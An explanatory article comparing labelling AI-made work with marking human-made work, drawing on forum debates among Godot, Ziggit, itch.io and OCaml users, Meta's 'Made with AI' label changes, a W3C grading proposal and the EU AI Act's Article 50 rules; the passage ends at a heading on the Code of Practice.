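# Whether AI-made work should carry a label while human-made work goes unmarked

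## The two labelling defaults and what a missing label can mean

AI labelling is the practice of telling people that artificial intelligence made or altered a text, picture, recording or computer program. Any labelling rule needs a default, which determines which kind of work must or may carry a label and which kind stays unmarked. The usual default is to label AI-made work. European Union law takes this approach and requires clear labels in key cases from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The reverse default is to label human-made work and leave everything else unmarked.

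Both defaults came up in early 2026 on the forum of Godot, a free game engine whose users share code, art and add-ons. In the thread *Add an "ai-assisted" tag or something similar, especially for Resources people make*, a user asked the forum to require an "ai-assisted" tag on any shared resource that AI had generated or heavily assisted. The user, who did not want a ban, worried that newcomers might build a game on a library without knowing that a model wrote it, and then run into bugs that the person who posted it could not fix.

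Later in the Godot thread, another user proposed reversing the rule and marking only work that is "100% Manually Coded". The user reasoned that AI is now a standard part of a developer's toolkit, so AI assistance is the new baseline and it is more logical to label the exception. This baseline argument is much like the one Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, has made against AI tags in game stores. The proposal was unpopular on the forum. One user asked why people who write their own code should do the extra work, when the burden ought to fall on those who use language models. Another feared that a "100% Human" tag would make AI look like the normal way to write code. A third compared the proposal to organic food labelling, where shoppers assume that unmarked vegetables were grown with chemicals, and wondered whether players would ever accept AI as the same kind of default.

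A user in the thread later returned to the food comparison to support the reverse tag, which would mark human-made work. Nobody sells bread marked "not gluten free", the user pointed out, and there are no "not vegan" or "not halal" marks either. People who care look for the positive mark, and everyone else ignores the matter. The comparison fits how people would look for a label, but it works less well for checking whether the label is true. A laboratory can measure gluten, whereas another poster in the thread observed that it is very difficult to confirm whether someone used AI.

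Almost two months after the opening post, users were still asking whether the tag would come. Godot's official Asset Store, however, takes the opening poster's side. Godot's *Help* page allows AI-made assets and code, but uploaders must disclose what AI generated or how it helped. Human-made assets need no mark. The project is stricter about the engine's own source code. Godot (2026) announced that people must write all of it, a requirement that serves most of the purpose of a label. Contributors may use AI only for menial jobs such as code completion, and they must disclose any use.

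### Four kinds of mark

An *AI label* is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered a work. It covers how the work was made, but not whether it misleads. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) draws on Wittenberg and colleagues' distinction between such process-based labels and harm-based labels, which warn that content may deceive. Content can easily deceive without AI, as an old photograph with a false caption does, and an AI-made illustration may deceive nobody.

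A *human-made mark* is a notice or certificate that a person made the work without generative AI, or used it only within a stated limit. The Society of Authors in the United Kingdom offers authors and publishers a "human authored" logo. According to *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026), the logo is for books whose authors have not used AI to generate text, so an author who used a chatbot for research could presumably still claim it. The Writers' Union of Canada launched its own certification programme in late November 2026. One of the first questions was how the union would verify honest use, according to *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), an account by someone who worked on the programme.

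A *machine-readable mark* is a signal in a file that software can read but people usually cannot see. It may be metadata (descriptive data stored alongside the content) or a watermark (an identifier hidden in the content). Watermarks can survive cropping and screenshots, according to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, but detection is statistical and sometimes misses a watermark or reports one that isn't there. The mark informs people only when a program reads it and displays something. For example, TikTok adds an AI label when an uploaded file carries metadata indicating AI generation. Labels can also come from uploaders. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a paper on EU law, notes that current labelling structures often rely on the uploader, who may declare AI use through a toggle or a disclosure field.

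A *provenance record* is signed data, attached to a file, that describes how people or tools captured, generated and edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for these records, known publicly as Content Credentials. Altering a signed file invalidates its signature, which protects the record against tampering. C2PA says explicitly that its specifications check whether the data belong to the file and are intact, not whether they are true. Cameras and image generators can both write provenance records, so the technology favours neither default.

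### Four schemes and three readings of a blank

There are four possible labelling schemes: label only AI-made work, label only human-made work, label both, or label neither. A reader can take the absence of any label as a sign that a person made the work, as a sign that AI made it, or as no evidence either way. Which reading is sensible depends on the scheme and on whether makers have to follow it.

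Where a rule requires AI labels, readers may take a missing label to mean that a person made the work. Ziggit, a forum for the programming language Zig, has such a rule. Its *AI/LLM Policy Updates* requires members who show off a project to disclose AI use and add an "llm" tag, with a separate "llm-deps" tag for projects that rely on other people's AI-assisted code. If an author forgets the tag, regular members can add it. Without such a rule, that inference is much weaker, because the author may have used AI without saying so.

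When only some AI-made images are labelled, people seem to take a missing label as some sign that an image is authentic. This tendency is called implied authenticity. In two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI-made images made the unlabelled ones look more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the same effect in Germany with Instagram-style posts, but it was about a fifth as large as the drop in perceived authenticity that the labels caused directly.

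If human-made work carries the mark instead, people may presume that unmarked work is AI-made. But the marks that authors' organisations now offer are voluntary, and a novelist who has never heard of them will not use one. The presumption is fair only if nearly every human maker who qualifies claims the mark. That could happen without compulsion if the mark is cheap and buyers value it, because everyone entitled to it would have a reason to use it and the remaining works would be mostly AI-made. If the mark is expensive or few buyers care, human makers will not bother, and their work will be mistaken for AI output. The two defaults therefore need different kinds of enforcement. Makers who expect an AI label to reduce their readership or sales will leave it off unless someone obliges them to add it, while a human-made mark mainly needs protection against false claims.

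Before Ziggit adopted its rule, its members debated the alternative at length in *Ziggit and Large Language Models*. One moderator favoured a strict "handmade" category, which would spare volunteers from ruling on how much AI went into a project and nudge authors who almost qualified to explain what they had used AI for. Another member thought AI tags fail on open forums because newcomers and low-effort posters do not know to use them. These are good practical arguments, but the moderators chose the AI tag because members who did not want to see AI-assisted projects could easily hide them by muting it.

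The games marketplace itch.io labels both AI-made and human-made work. In *Generative AI Disclosure tagging*, its administrator, leafo (2024), announced a form that asks whether a project contains the results of generative AI. A "yes" adds an "AI Generated" tag and a "no" adds a "No AI" tag. The form is compulsory for people who publish assets (art, sound or code for use in other games) and optional for everyone else. leafo added that "No AI" is not the strict negative of "AI Generated", because a page whose creator never filled in the form gets neither tag. A missing tag on itch.io therefore means that it is unknown whether the project contains AI-generated work. Missing tags should become rare for assets, since AI-made assets without the tag lose their place in the site's browse pages. A Ziggit member who also wanted both tags thought a missing label would be a polite conversation starter.

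Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Either label strengthened an early brain response compared with no label, with no clear difference between the two. The researchers suggest that labelling both kinds of face could reduce guesswork about unmarked ones, but they did not measure what viewers concluded when a label was missing.

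If nobody labels anything, a missing label gives no information about who or what made a work. Even so, according to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, viewers without labels tend to credit the works they like to people, whatever the source. IPTC anticipates that as provenance records become common, audiences may treat content without one as suspect, whether a person or AI made it. IPTC promotes the technology, so its forecast is partly a hope. Most software currently does not show Content Credentials to users by default.

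### When the two defaults are equivalent

Suppose AI made 900 of 1,000 works and people made the other 100. Suppose also that each work is clearly one or the other, every required label is present and true, and readers know which labelling scheme applies.

| Scheme | Works with a label | Works left blank | What a blank means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made work only | 900 | 100 | A person made it |
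| Mark human-made work only | 100 | 900 | AI made it |
| Label both | 1,000 | 0 | No blanks occur |
| Label neither | 0 | 1,000 | Origin unknown |

Without labels, a reader's best strategy is to guess "AI" every time, which misclassifies the 100 human-made works. Under either default, a reader who knows the rule classifies every work correctly. Labelling the 900 AI works separates them from the rest exactly as marking the 100 human-made works does, so swapping labels and blanks converts one scheme into the other. Before seeing any labels, the reader has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty per work, and both schemes remove all of it.

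The two defaults would still be equivalent if the proportions were different, for example with 100 AI-made works and 900 human ones. This is a problem for the baseline argument in its simplest form, because AI use being normal does not by itself make a human-made mark more informative than an AI label. Labelling the exception does require fewer labels, in this example 100 instead of 900.

So the choice of default can matter only where real labelling differs from the example, or because of the labels' cost and connotations. That leaves four questions.

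If only AI-made work is labelled, an AI-made work missing its label passes for human-made, whereas if only human-made work is labelled, a human-made work missing its label passes for AI-made, and the mistake harms different people. In a discussion of an AI tag, one Godot user who works openly with an AI assistant predicted that people posting careless AI code would ignore the tag, while those who disclosed honestly would lose their audience. The original poster accepted that some would ignore it but replied that the tag would still help others decide what to put in their own games. Files also lose their labels when they are shared online. LinkedIn, for example, displays Content Credentials on an image but strips the data from the copy it serves.

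The usual default, labelling only AI-made work, exposes human makers to wrongful AI labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found 13 platforms that say they add AI labels automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offer a way to appeal when human-made work is labelled as AI. Automatic detection can be unreliable. When a Godot user ran a hand-written function through a detector, it rated the code 97% likely to be AI, then "100% likely human" after the user added a few comments. The reverse default, labelling only human-made work, rewards anyone who uses AI and claims the human-made mark. Viewers may not notice false labels either. Mitrevska and colleagues argue that people have little basis for rejecting a wrong label on a realistic face. Their data weaken this claim somewhat, because a later brain response grew when the label contradicted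 the face's true origin, so something in the pictures must have revealed that origin. However, the researchers had picked AI faces that earlier raters reliably recognised as AI-made.

Marking whichever kind of work is rarer takes fewer labels, but this favours marking it only if every label takes the same time and money. Ticking a box to disclose AI use takes seconds, while a certificate of human authorship may require drafts, fees or an inspection. In that case, certifying 100 human-made works could take more time and money than labelling 900 AI-made ones.

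People can read more into a label than where the work came from. In the Godot thread, a user warned that an AI tag would also raise doubts about copyright, since whoever offers an AI-made asset may not own it. Another guessed that people resist the tag because it sets them apart from real programmers. Altay and Gilardi, whose work *Unspectacular Feed* cites, linked readers' scepticism towards headlines with an AI label to the assumption that a machine had done the whole job. A human-made label can suggest craft and effort, which can make it less accurate. One Ziggit member wanted the forum's tags to stay neutral because people have an incentive to lie to get a tag that confers prestige.

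## What counts as AI-made when people and AI work together

Many works are partly AI-made and partly human-made, unlike those in the example of 1,000 works, where each was clearly one or the other. A photographer may take a picture and then use an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin from it. A programmer may design a library and have a model write most of the code. A rule that requires AI labels has to specify which of these people must add one, and a scheme for human-made marks has to specify which of them may use one.

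People usually draw the line in one of three places. Under an *any-use line*, a work is AI-made if its maker used AI at any point. Under a *share line*, it is AI-made if AI produced more than a certain share of the output, such as half the words. Under a *decision line*, the answer depends on who made the choices that matter, such as what a picture shows or how a program solves its problem.

### Three lines and five hard cases

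The easiest rule to state is that any use of AI makes a work AI-made. Hernández, Rothgang and Broshi (2025) discussed disclosure for Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and Violeta Hernández thought the simplest policy would be a uniform requirement, with only a minor mention for minor uses. But the rule depends on what counts as AI. Members of a forum for interactive fiction (text-based games) argued about this in *Classifying and Labeling AI-Developed Works [Developed without AI]*. One of them, who writes compilers, pointed out that a compiler also produces code that no person wrote. Programmers have used autocomplete and automatic refactoring for years, and hardly anyone objects. Some members therefore thought "No AI" was a clearer label than "Human Made", since it names what people object to.

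A rule that labels work by the share AI made needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. In July 2026 the developers of GHC, a compiler for the language Haskell, discussed a draft policy that asks contributors to acknowledge "substantive" use of a language model. The draft mentions 90%, 50% and 10% as possible meanings of "substantive" but sets no fixed rule and leaves contributors to judge. Moritz (2026), a contributor, found the policy partly hostile and expected other developers to treat people who use AI as second-class. The rule also needs a unit, because counting words, lines of code, pixels or seconds of sound can give different answers for the same work.

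Drawing the line by who made the decisions comes closest to what people in these debates seem to care about. When others on the interactive fiction forum compared language models to compilers, one member replied that a compiler translates an algorithm the programmer has already chosen, whereas a model may choose the algorithm itself. But nobody else can see who made a choice, and sometimes the author can't either. Hernández's main worry about AI in Mathlib was that it makes decisions its user might not notice. An author could therefore sincerely but wrongly report that humans made all the important decisions.

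| Work | Any-use line | Share line | Decision line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph after a generative tool removed a speck of dust | AI-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Person's essay after AI translated it | AI-made | AI-made, since AI chose nearly every word | Human-made in argument, doubtful in style |
| Person's melody with AI vocals | AI-made | Depends on whether notes or sound count | Human-made as a composition, AI-made as a performance |
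| Hand-written code interface with an AI-written implementation | AI-made | Usually AI-made | Depends on how much the interface settles |
| AI code that its author has fully rewritten | AI-made | Human-made | Human-made, unless the AI's design survives |

Counting any use of AI is the only test that gives a definite answer in every case, but its answer for the photograph is absurd. Whether the translated essay counts as human-made depends on what the reader cares about, because the argument is a person's but the prose is mostly the machine's. The song raises a similar problem. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists a song with AI-generated vocals among its examples of content that needs an AI label, whoever wrote the tune. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop listeners mistaking a synthetic voice for a singer's, but they can't learn from the label whether a person composed the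 song.

In programming, an interface lists a piece of code's functions, with their inputs and outputs, and the implementation is the code that carries them out. A careful interface can determine most of the design, but usually not how fast the code runs or what bugs it has. The Godot newcomer who might have to repair a stranger's library needs to know who wrote the implementation.

Whether the rewritten code still needs a label depends on which line is used. Under an any-use line, the label stays however much the author rewrites, because AI was used to make the work. Under a share line, enough rewriting can remove the label, because only the current version counts. Under a decision line, even rewriting every statement may not be enough, since the author could keep the structure that the model chose without considering alternatives.

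### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In 2024 Meta tried something close to labeling any use of AI, on a very large scale. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had considered a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. In February the board recommended that Meta label, rather than remove, AI-altered media that could mislead people, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Meta began adding the labels in May, whenever uploaders disclosed AI use or its systems detected an industry-standard AI signal in a file.

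Photographers soon found "Made with AI" on real photographs. Peter Yan asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, why a picture of Mount Fuji had the label. Yan had used a generative tool to remove a bin, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not*. PetaPixel, a photography news site, then removed a tiny speck from a photograph of a street in Istanbul with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop, and Instagram labelled the picture. When PetaPixel removed the same speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp, the result looked the same but no label appeared. Pasting the AI-edited picture into a new Photoshop document also removed the label.

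In TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*, Mosseri said the labels appeared because people were doing "benign things in Photoshop" that technically used AI, and Instagram was following the metadata in the file. The label depended on which tool the photographer had picked and whether the metadata survived, neither of which has much to do with how far the picture departs from the scene.

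Instagram also labelled Eric Paré's pictures from the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia. They are light paintings, photographs in which a moving light draws shapes during a long exposure, and Paré had even posted a photo of the back of the camera showing the shot. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) traced the label to a program that uses AI to reduce noise, the random speckling in a digital image. Setting a threshold for the share of pixels changed would not have fixed this. Noise reduction can alter pixels across the whole frame and leave the scene intact, whereas removing a bin alters few pixels but takes away something that was there. A pixel threshold could therefore label Paré's pictures but not Yan's, the opposite of what a viewer needs to judge whether the scene was real.

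In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". The company accepted that retouching tools had triggered the old label, and it was still working with other companies on the signals, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The new name was meant to cover content that people had made or edited with AI, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. This made the label false less often but also less informative, because a retouched photograph and a wholly synthetic one now carried the same label. Meta changed the display again in September, its second update in three months according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Posts with a signal that AI created them kept a visible label, but for posts that AI had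 only modified, Meta moved the information to a menu.

Few people click on an AI label for more detail. By Meta's count, Instagram users saw more than 330 million labelled items over 29 days in October 2024 and viewed the labels more than a trillion times. They clicked on a label or took a similar action a little over 60 million times, or about once for every 17,000 views. Many of those views must have been repeat views by the same people, but if viewers have to click to find out whether AI made an item or only retouched it, most will still not learn which it was.

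Moving the notice did not fix the errors. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Instagram was again putting an AI label on pictures that users had edited with ordinary tools, including the background remover in the design program Canva, while missing images that AI had generated.

Meta announced its current policy on 2 December 2026. Creators must label photorealistic AI-generated images and video, and realistic audio, if people could reasonably mistake them for authentic recordings (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Minor AI edits, cartoons and other clearly stylised work need no label. Before the announcement, Meta required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still images. The policy covers Facebook as well as Instagram (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals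 Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

When Meta detects a post without a required label, it stops recommending the post, and accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. Creators can restore recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives. In 2024, Paré's pictures got an unwanted label, but a photographer in the same position now could lose part of their audience until a reviewer corrects the mistake.

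The new rule depends on both how a work was made and whether it could deceive. It clearly exempts removing the speck of dust, much as EU law exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Removing the bin is less clear, and removing a person from a news photograph would be hard to call minor, even if it took the same tool and the same few seconds. For advertisements made with its own tools, Meta uses the phrase "materially edited" and gives resizing and colour correction as examples of changes that don't count. Such examples settle the easy cases, but someone still has to judge the rest.

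### Four grades instead of one line

Another option is to give up on a single line and grade the amount of AI involvement. In January 2026 the technologist David Weekly sent such a proposal to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. Weekly (2026) wanted authors to be able to label each element of a web page, so that a human-written article and an AI-generated sidebar could carry different labels. The label is machine-readable and takes one of four values:

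- `none`: no AI involvement.
- `ai-assisted`: a person wrote the content and AI edited or refined it.
- `ai-generated`: AI generated the content, with human prompting and review.
- `autonomous`: AI generated the content without human oversight.

A page can also carry the value `mixed` if its sections differ, according to Search Engine Journal. A W3C community group is now working on the proposal, partly to help publishers comply with the EU's AI Act. Community groups are open to anyone, and W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Content Disclosure Community Group* (2026) describes this one as a community initiative, so the four values are not a W3C standard.

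Weekly and a collaborator, Doğu Abaris, presented the idea at a W3C meeting in March. According to the minutes, W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026), one participant asked for examples that separate `ai-assisted` from `ai-generated`. Weekly agreed that this was probably the fuzziest part of the proposal and wondered whether the distinction depended on who wrote the first draft. The participant replied with the case of someone who gives an AI rough notes in bullet points and gets back a finished memo. The notes are a first draft in one sense, but the AI wrote every sentence of the memo.

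The top grade, `autonomous`, had a different problem because it could apply to content made without AI. Asked about data that comes straight from a database or a sensor, Weekly thought `autonomous` would fit, because nobody had reviewed the data before publication. Another participant objected that the label would then no longer be an AI disclosure. The objection is fair, since the lower three grades mostly depend on who wrote the content, while `autonomous` depends on whether a person checked it.

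### Grading one OCaml module

In April 2026 the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy adapted the four values for the programming language OCaml in *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*. Madhavapeddy wanted to distinguish carefully handcrafted libraries from experiments that look perfectly formed but are "(well typed) slop". A yes-or-no flag was too crude because Madhavapeddy's own code ranged from whole modules built from a one-line prompt to hand-written logic with some AI boilerplate.

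Authors can annotate a whole package, a file or a single function. A part without its own annotation inherits the value of the nearest larger part that has one. Authors separately annotate an OCaml module's interface file (`.mli`) and implementation file (`.ml`). Code with no annotation at any level has the status "unknown". Madhavapeddy reserves `none` for authors who want to state explicitly that a person wrote the code, although tools could add it automatically to code from before 2022.

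Suppose a programmer publishes a calendar package and marks all of it `ai-assisted`. In its `Dates` module, the programmer wrote the interface and one function, `is_leap_year`, without AI, and a model wrote the rest of the implementation.

| Part | Programmer's annotation | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package | `ai-assisted` | `ai-assisted` |
| `dates.mli`, the interface | `none` | `none` |
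| `dates.ml`, the implementation | `ai-generated` | `ai-generated` |
| `is_leap_year`, in `dates.ml` | `none` | `none` |
| `add_days`, in `dates.ml` | Nothing | `ai-generated`, from `dates.ml` |

The hand-written interface needs its own annotation. Without one it would inherit `ai-assisted` from the package, although no AI touched it.

If the programmer reviews the implementation and improves it by hand, Madhavapeddy downgrades the annotation from `ai-generated` to `ai-assisted`. After a substantial rewrite, Madhavapeddy removes the annotation and claims the code fully, on the principle that disclosure should describe the code as it is now.

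The inheritance rule complicates that last step. If the programmer deletes the annotation from `dates.ml`, the file inherits `ai-assisted` from the package. If the package has no annotation either, the file becomes "unknown", the same status as code whose author never thought about disclosure. To mark the file as their own, the programmer would have to write `none`, but the vocabulary defines `none` as no AI involvement, and a model wrote the first version. The scheme has no value for code that AI wrote and a programmer later made their own.

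Edwin Török pointed out to Madhavapeddy that Linux kernel developers must put an "Assisted-by" tag in the record of each change that had AI help. They use the same tag for ordinary analysis tools and distinguish AI by the format of the name. Each tag describes only one change, so it stays true even if someone later rewrites the code. Madhavapeddy avoided change records because programmers often merge or rearrange them, which can destroy the attribution, while an annotation in the source file survives.

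Programmers who replied in the forum thread *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* were interested but had practical objections. Several preferred to attach the information to a file's licence rather than use a system specific to OCaml, because many projects mix languages. One expected the list of models to become unmanageably long as contributors used different vendors. Another doubted that disclosure would achieve much, because open-source licences had done little to restrain AI companies.

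Madhavapeddy later doubted that the scheme would take off. Even close colleagues were reluctant to disclose AI use. Some feared that it would look bad, some treated AI as part of their code editor, and others were not computing experts and didn't distinguish AI from their other tools. The first reason is a problem of incentives, but the other two come from the unclear line between AI and other tools, since people can't reliably report AI use that they don't recognise.

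### Do grades solve the problem?

Four grades have three boundaries, so grading multiplies the problem of where to draw the line. The boundary between `none` and `ai-assisted` is the any-use line, which is hard to apply to spelling checkers and noise reduction. The boundary between `ai-assisted` and `ai-generated` is somewhere near the share and decision lines. Authors who worry about how disclosure looks have a reason to choose the milder grade, and the rough-notes example suggests that they could often defend it.

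Confusing two neighbouring grades does less harm than confusing "human" with "AI". Grades also let readers choose their own threshold. A cautious company could reject only `autonomous` code, while a project that forbids AI could accept only code graded `none`. With a single line between "human" and "AI", whoever writes the labelling rule sets the threshold for everyone.

The larger benefit in the OCaml example comes from labelling the parts separately. No single label fits a hand-written interface with an AI-written implementation, but each file can easily have its own. A member of the interactive fiction forum similarly wanted to know whether AI had a part in a text adventure's story and whether it had a part in the code. Separate labels suit any work that can be divided into parts, such as software and web pages. A finished recording combines the human melody and the AI voice in the same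 sound, so its maker would have to describe the parts in words. The translated essay can't be divided at all, and neither middle grade describes it well, because a person wrote the argument but the AI did far more than edit or refine the text.

Grades are therefore worth having for code and web pages, where they can stay attached to each part, but they are less useful for photographs, songs and prose. Somebody still has to choose a cutoff between grades for a shop filter, a competition rule or a notice on a social media post, because each requires a yes-or-no decision.

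### How the line affects the choice of default

Suppose AI made 100 of 1,000 works almost entirely, and people made the other 900, using some AI help on 850 of them and none on 50. If the assisted works count as human-made, there are 100 AI-made works and 900 human-made ones. If any use of AI makes a work AI-made, there are 950 AI-made works and 50 human-made ones. Labeling only the AI-made works therefore takes fewer labels under the first definition, while labeling only the human-made works takes fewer under the second.

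An AI label is also of little use if 950 works out of 1,000 carry it. A reader who hides every labeled work to avoid the 100 that AI made almost entirely loses 850 that people mostly made. These numbers are invented, but they may soon be close to reality. According to W3C's minutes, Weekly expects all web content to be at least partly AI-assisted within a few years. If that happens, a line drawn at any use of AI would put an AI label on every page.

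The same line makes a human-made mark almost impossible to earn. Neither Paré nor a novelist who accepted one suggestion from a grammar checker would qualify. Those who do qualify may not be sure they do, because ordinary software now includes AI features that not everyone notices. On the interactive fiction forum, even a member who proposed a "Made Without AI" category allowed a little AI for reference, because it is "becoming almost unavoidable". The Society of Authors' logo is easier to earn because it rules out only AI-generated text.

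Some of the disagreement about defaults is therefore about what counts as AI-made. People who say that AI is now normal are often using an any-use count, which includes autocomplete and routine help. On that count, it looks sensible to mark the few works made without AI. People who want AI labels tend to have wholly generated pictures or unreviewed code in mind, and those may still be a minority of works in many fields. Both groups can be right about their own count, but even if most works involve some AI, it doesn't follow that an unmarked work is probably AI-made in the stronger sense. In the example, 95% of works involve AI, but AI made only 10% of them almost entirely.

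The two kinds of mark could also have different thresholds. An AI label could apply only where AI made most of the important decisions, and a human-made mark only where the maker used no generative AI. In the example, 100 works would carry an AI label, 50 would carry a human-made mark and 850 would carry neither. If everyone followed the rules, a missing mark would mean that a person made the work with some help from AI, which is true of most of these works.

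## Where the law puts the duty to label

Current law mostly requires labels on AI-made work and leaves human-made work unmarked. The European Union, China, India, California and New York all require marks or labels, but only on some AI-made work. Their rules differ on which works need a label, whether the label must be visible, and whether the AI company or its customer has to add it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is among the broadest of these rules. It splits the duty between providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use the system professionally. Providers must put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Deployers must add labels that people can see or hear, but only to deepfakes and some kinds of text. Article 50 also requires notices for chatbots and emotion-recognition systems, but these concern how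 people deal with AI rather than who made a work.

The deployer isn't always obvious. If a company commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer and the company has no duty to label, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A company that builds its own image generator and uses it to make deepfakes has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

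### Hidden marks from providers

The provider's duty covers audio, images, video and text. It applies even if a person made part of the work, and providers of free, open-source systems must also comply. Providers can use watermarks, metadata or other techniques, as long as the marks are effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible. They don't need to record a work's full editing history.

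Providers must also give people a way to detect the marks. Article 50 requires providers to inform people by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission takes this to mean the moment someone opens the detection tool to check a file, so a person who never checks will not learn that AI made the content.

### Visible labels from deployers

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, things, places or events and that someone could mistake for authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "real" loosely. A realistic but invented person counts because such a person could exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. The likely audience matters, so a video that would fool the children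 who will probably see it can be a deepfake even if most adults would not believe it.

Like Meta's new policy, this definition depends on both how the content was made and whether it could deceive. It leaves out small edits, so removing a passer-by from the background of a photograph usually does not create a deepfake, although substantial changes to the background of a press photograph might. The test for the provider's hidden mark is slightly different, since removing an object needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. Peter Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji with the bin removed would probably need neither a mark nor a label.

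Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's examples include films with digitally de-aged actors and AI music in the style of an existing artist. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary disclosure rule applies.

AI-written text needs a visible label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or most product descriptions.

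Even AI-generated text on public affairs needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has had control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Publishers should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

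A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has properly checked it. This exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about unchecked text, because someone is accountable for the errors. It doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article, because a missing label on a European news site that follows the rules means only that a person wrote the article or that someone checked it.

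Under the AI Act, private individuals have no duty to label their deepfakes, even if they post them on social media, so a private person's fake video of a politician can circulate with only the provider's hidden mark. People who regularly earn money from their posts count as professionals and must label their deepfakes. A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, very large platforms may use prominent labels as one way to reduce risks to elections and public debate.

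Suppose a local newspaper and its readers use commercial AI systems in the following ways.

| AI output | Provider's hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's realistic video of the mayor giving a speech | Required | Required |
| A similar video that a reader makes for fun and posts online | Required | Not required |
| A report on a council meeting that nobody checked | Required | Required |
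| The same report after an editor checks it and takes responsibility | Required | Not required |
| A fantasy story for the weekend edition | Required | Not required |
| A translation of a person's short story | Not required | Not required |
| Code for the newspaper's website | Not required | Not required |

AI produced all seven, but readers would see a label on only two.

### Source code, translations and other exclusions

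The exclusion of source code matters most for the debates among Godot and OCaml programmers. Article 50 covers text, and code is text, but the European Commission considers code outside the provider's duty. The Commission defines source code as content in a programming or similar language that is "intended to be interpreted, compiled or executed by a computing system". The exclusion also covers software libraries, configuration files and any comments in ordinary language that are an integral part of the code.

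The Commission says the marks are meant to help people recognise AI-made content and so reduce deception and manipulation. It therefore concludes that the duty does not cover content that is unrelated to that aim and is either imperceptible to people or "not intended to be interpreted, verified or acted upon by natural persons".

This defence fits compiled programs better than source code. Programmers read, check and act on source code when they review a contribution or repair a library, and comments are written only for people. A better defence of the exclusion is that AI-written code seldom misleads the public about people or events. The Godot newcomer's problem with buggy libraries is real but has little to do with misinformation.

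The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could still decide that code counts as text. For now, programmers who want AI labels on code have to rely on the rules of forums, stores and individual projects.

Very short outputs are also excluded. The Commission's examples are single words, image captions, interface labels, icons and alt text (the short descriptions that screen readers use for images).

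Providers need not mark standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the original or its meaning. This exempts correcting grammar, reducing noise, minor cropping, removing dust spots and colouring black-and-white film. Replacing a face or inserting a person into a picture requires a mark.

The Commission also lists AI translations among the exempt changes, because its test is whether the meaning, style or intent has changed. A rule based on the share of text that AI produced would count them as AI-made. An AI summary needs a mark, and so does a paraphrase that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. A publisher may still have to put a visible label on some translations. The Commission's examples of the editorial exception include a translated article that a person has reviewed, which suggests that a news site would have to label an unreviewed translation about public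 affairs.

Some narrower exemptions apply to industry. A company's internal technical documents need no marks if only a limited group of staff will use them, and film and game studios need to mark only the finished product, not the material they generate along the way. Providers can also leave out the marks in games and virtual reality if nobody records the AI-generated scenes, marking them is not technically feasible, and players know that AI is involved.

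The EU therefore requires labels for only some uses of AI. Many of the 850 AI-assisted works in the earlier example would need no label if the AI helped with grammar, noise reduction or translation.

### The Code of Practice, deadlines and fines

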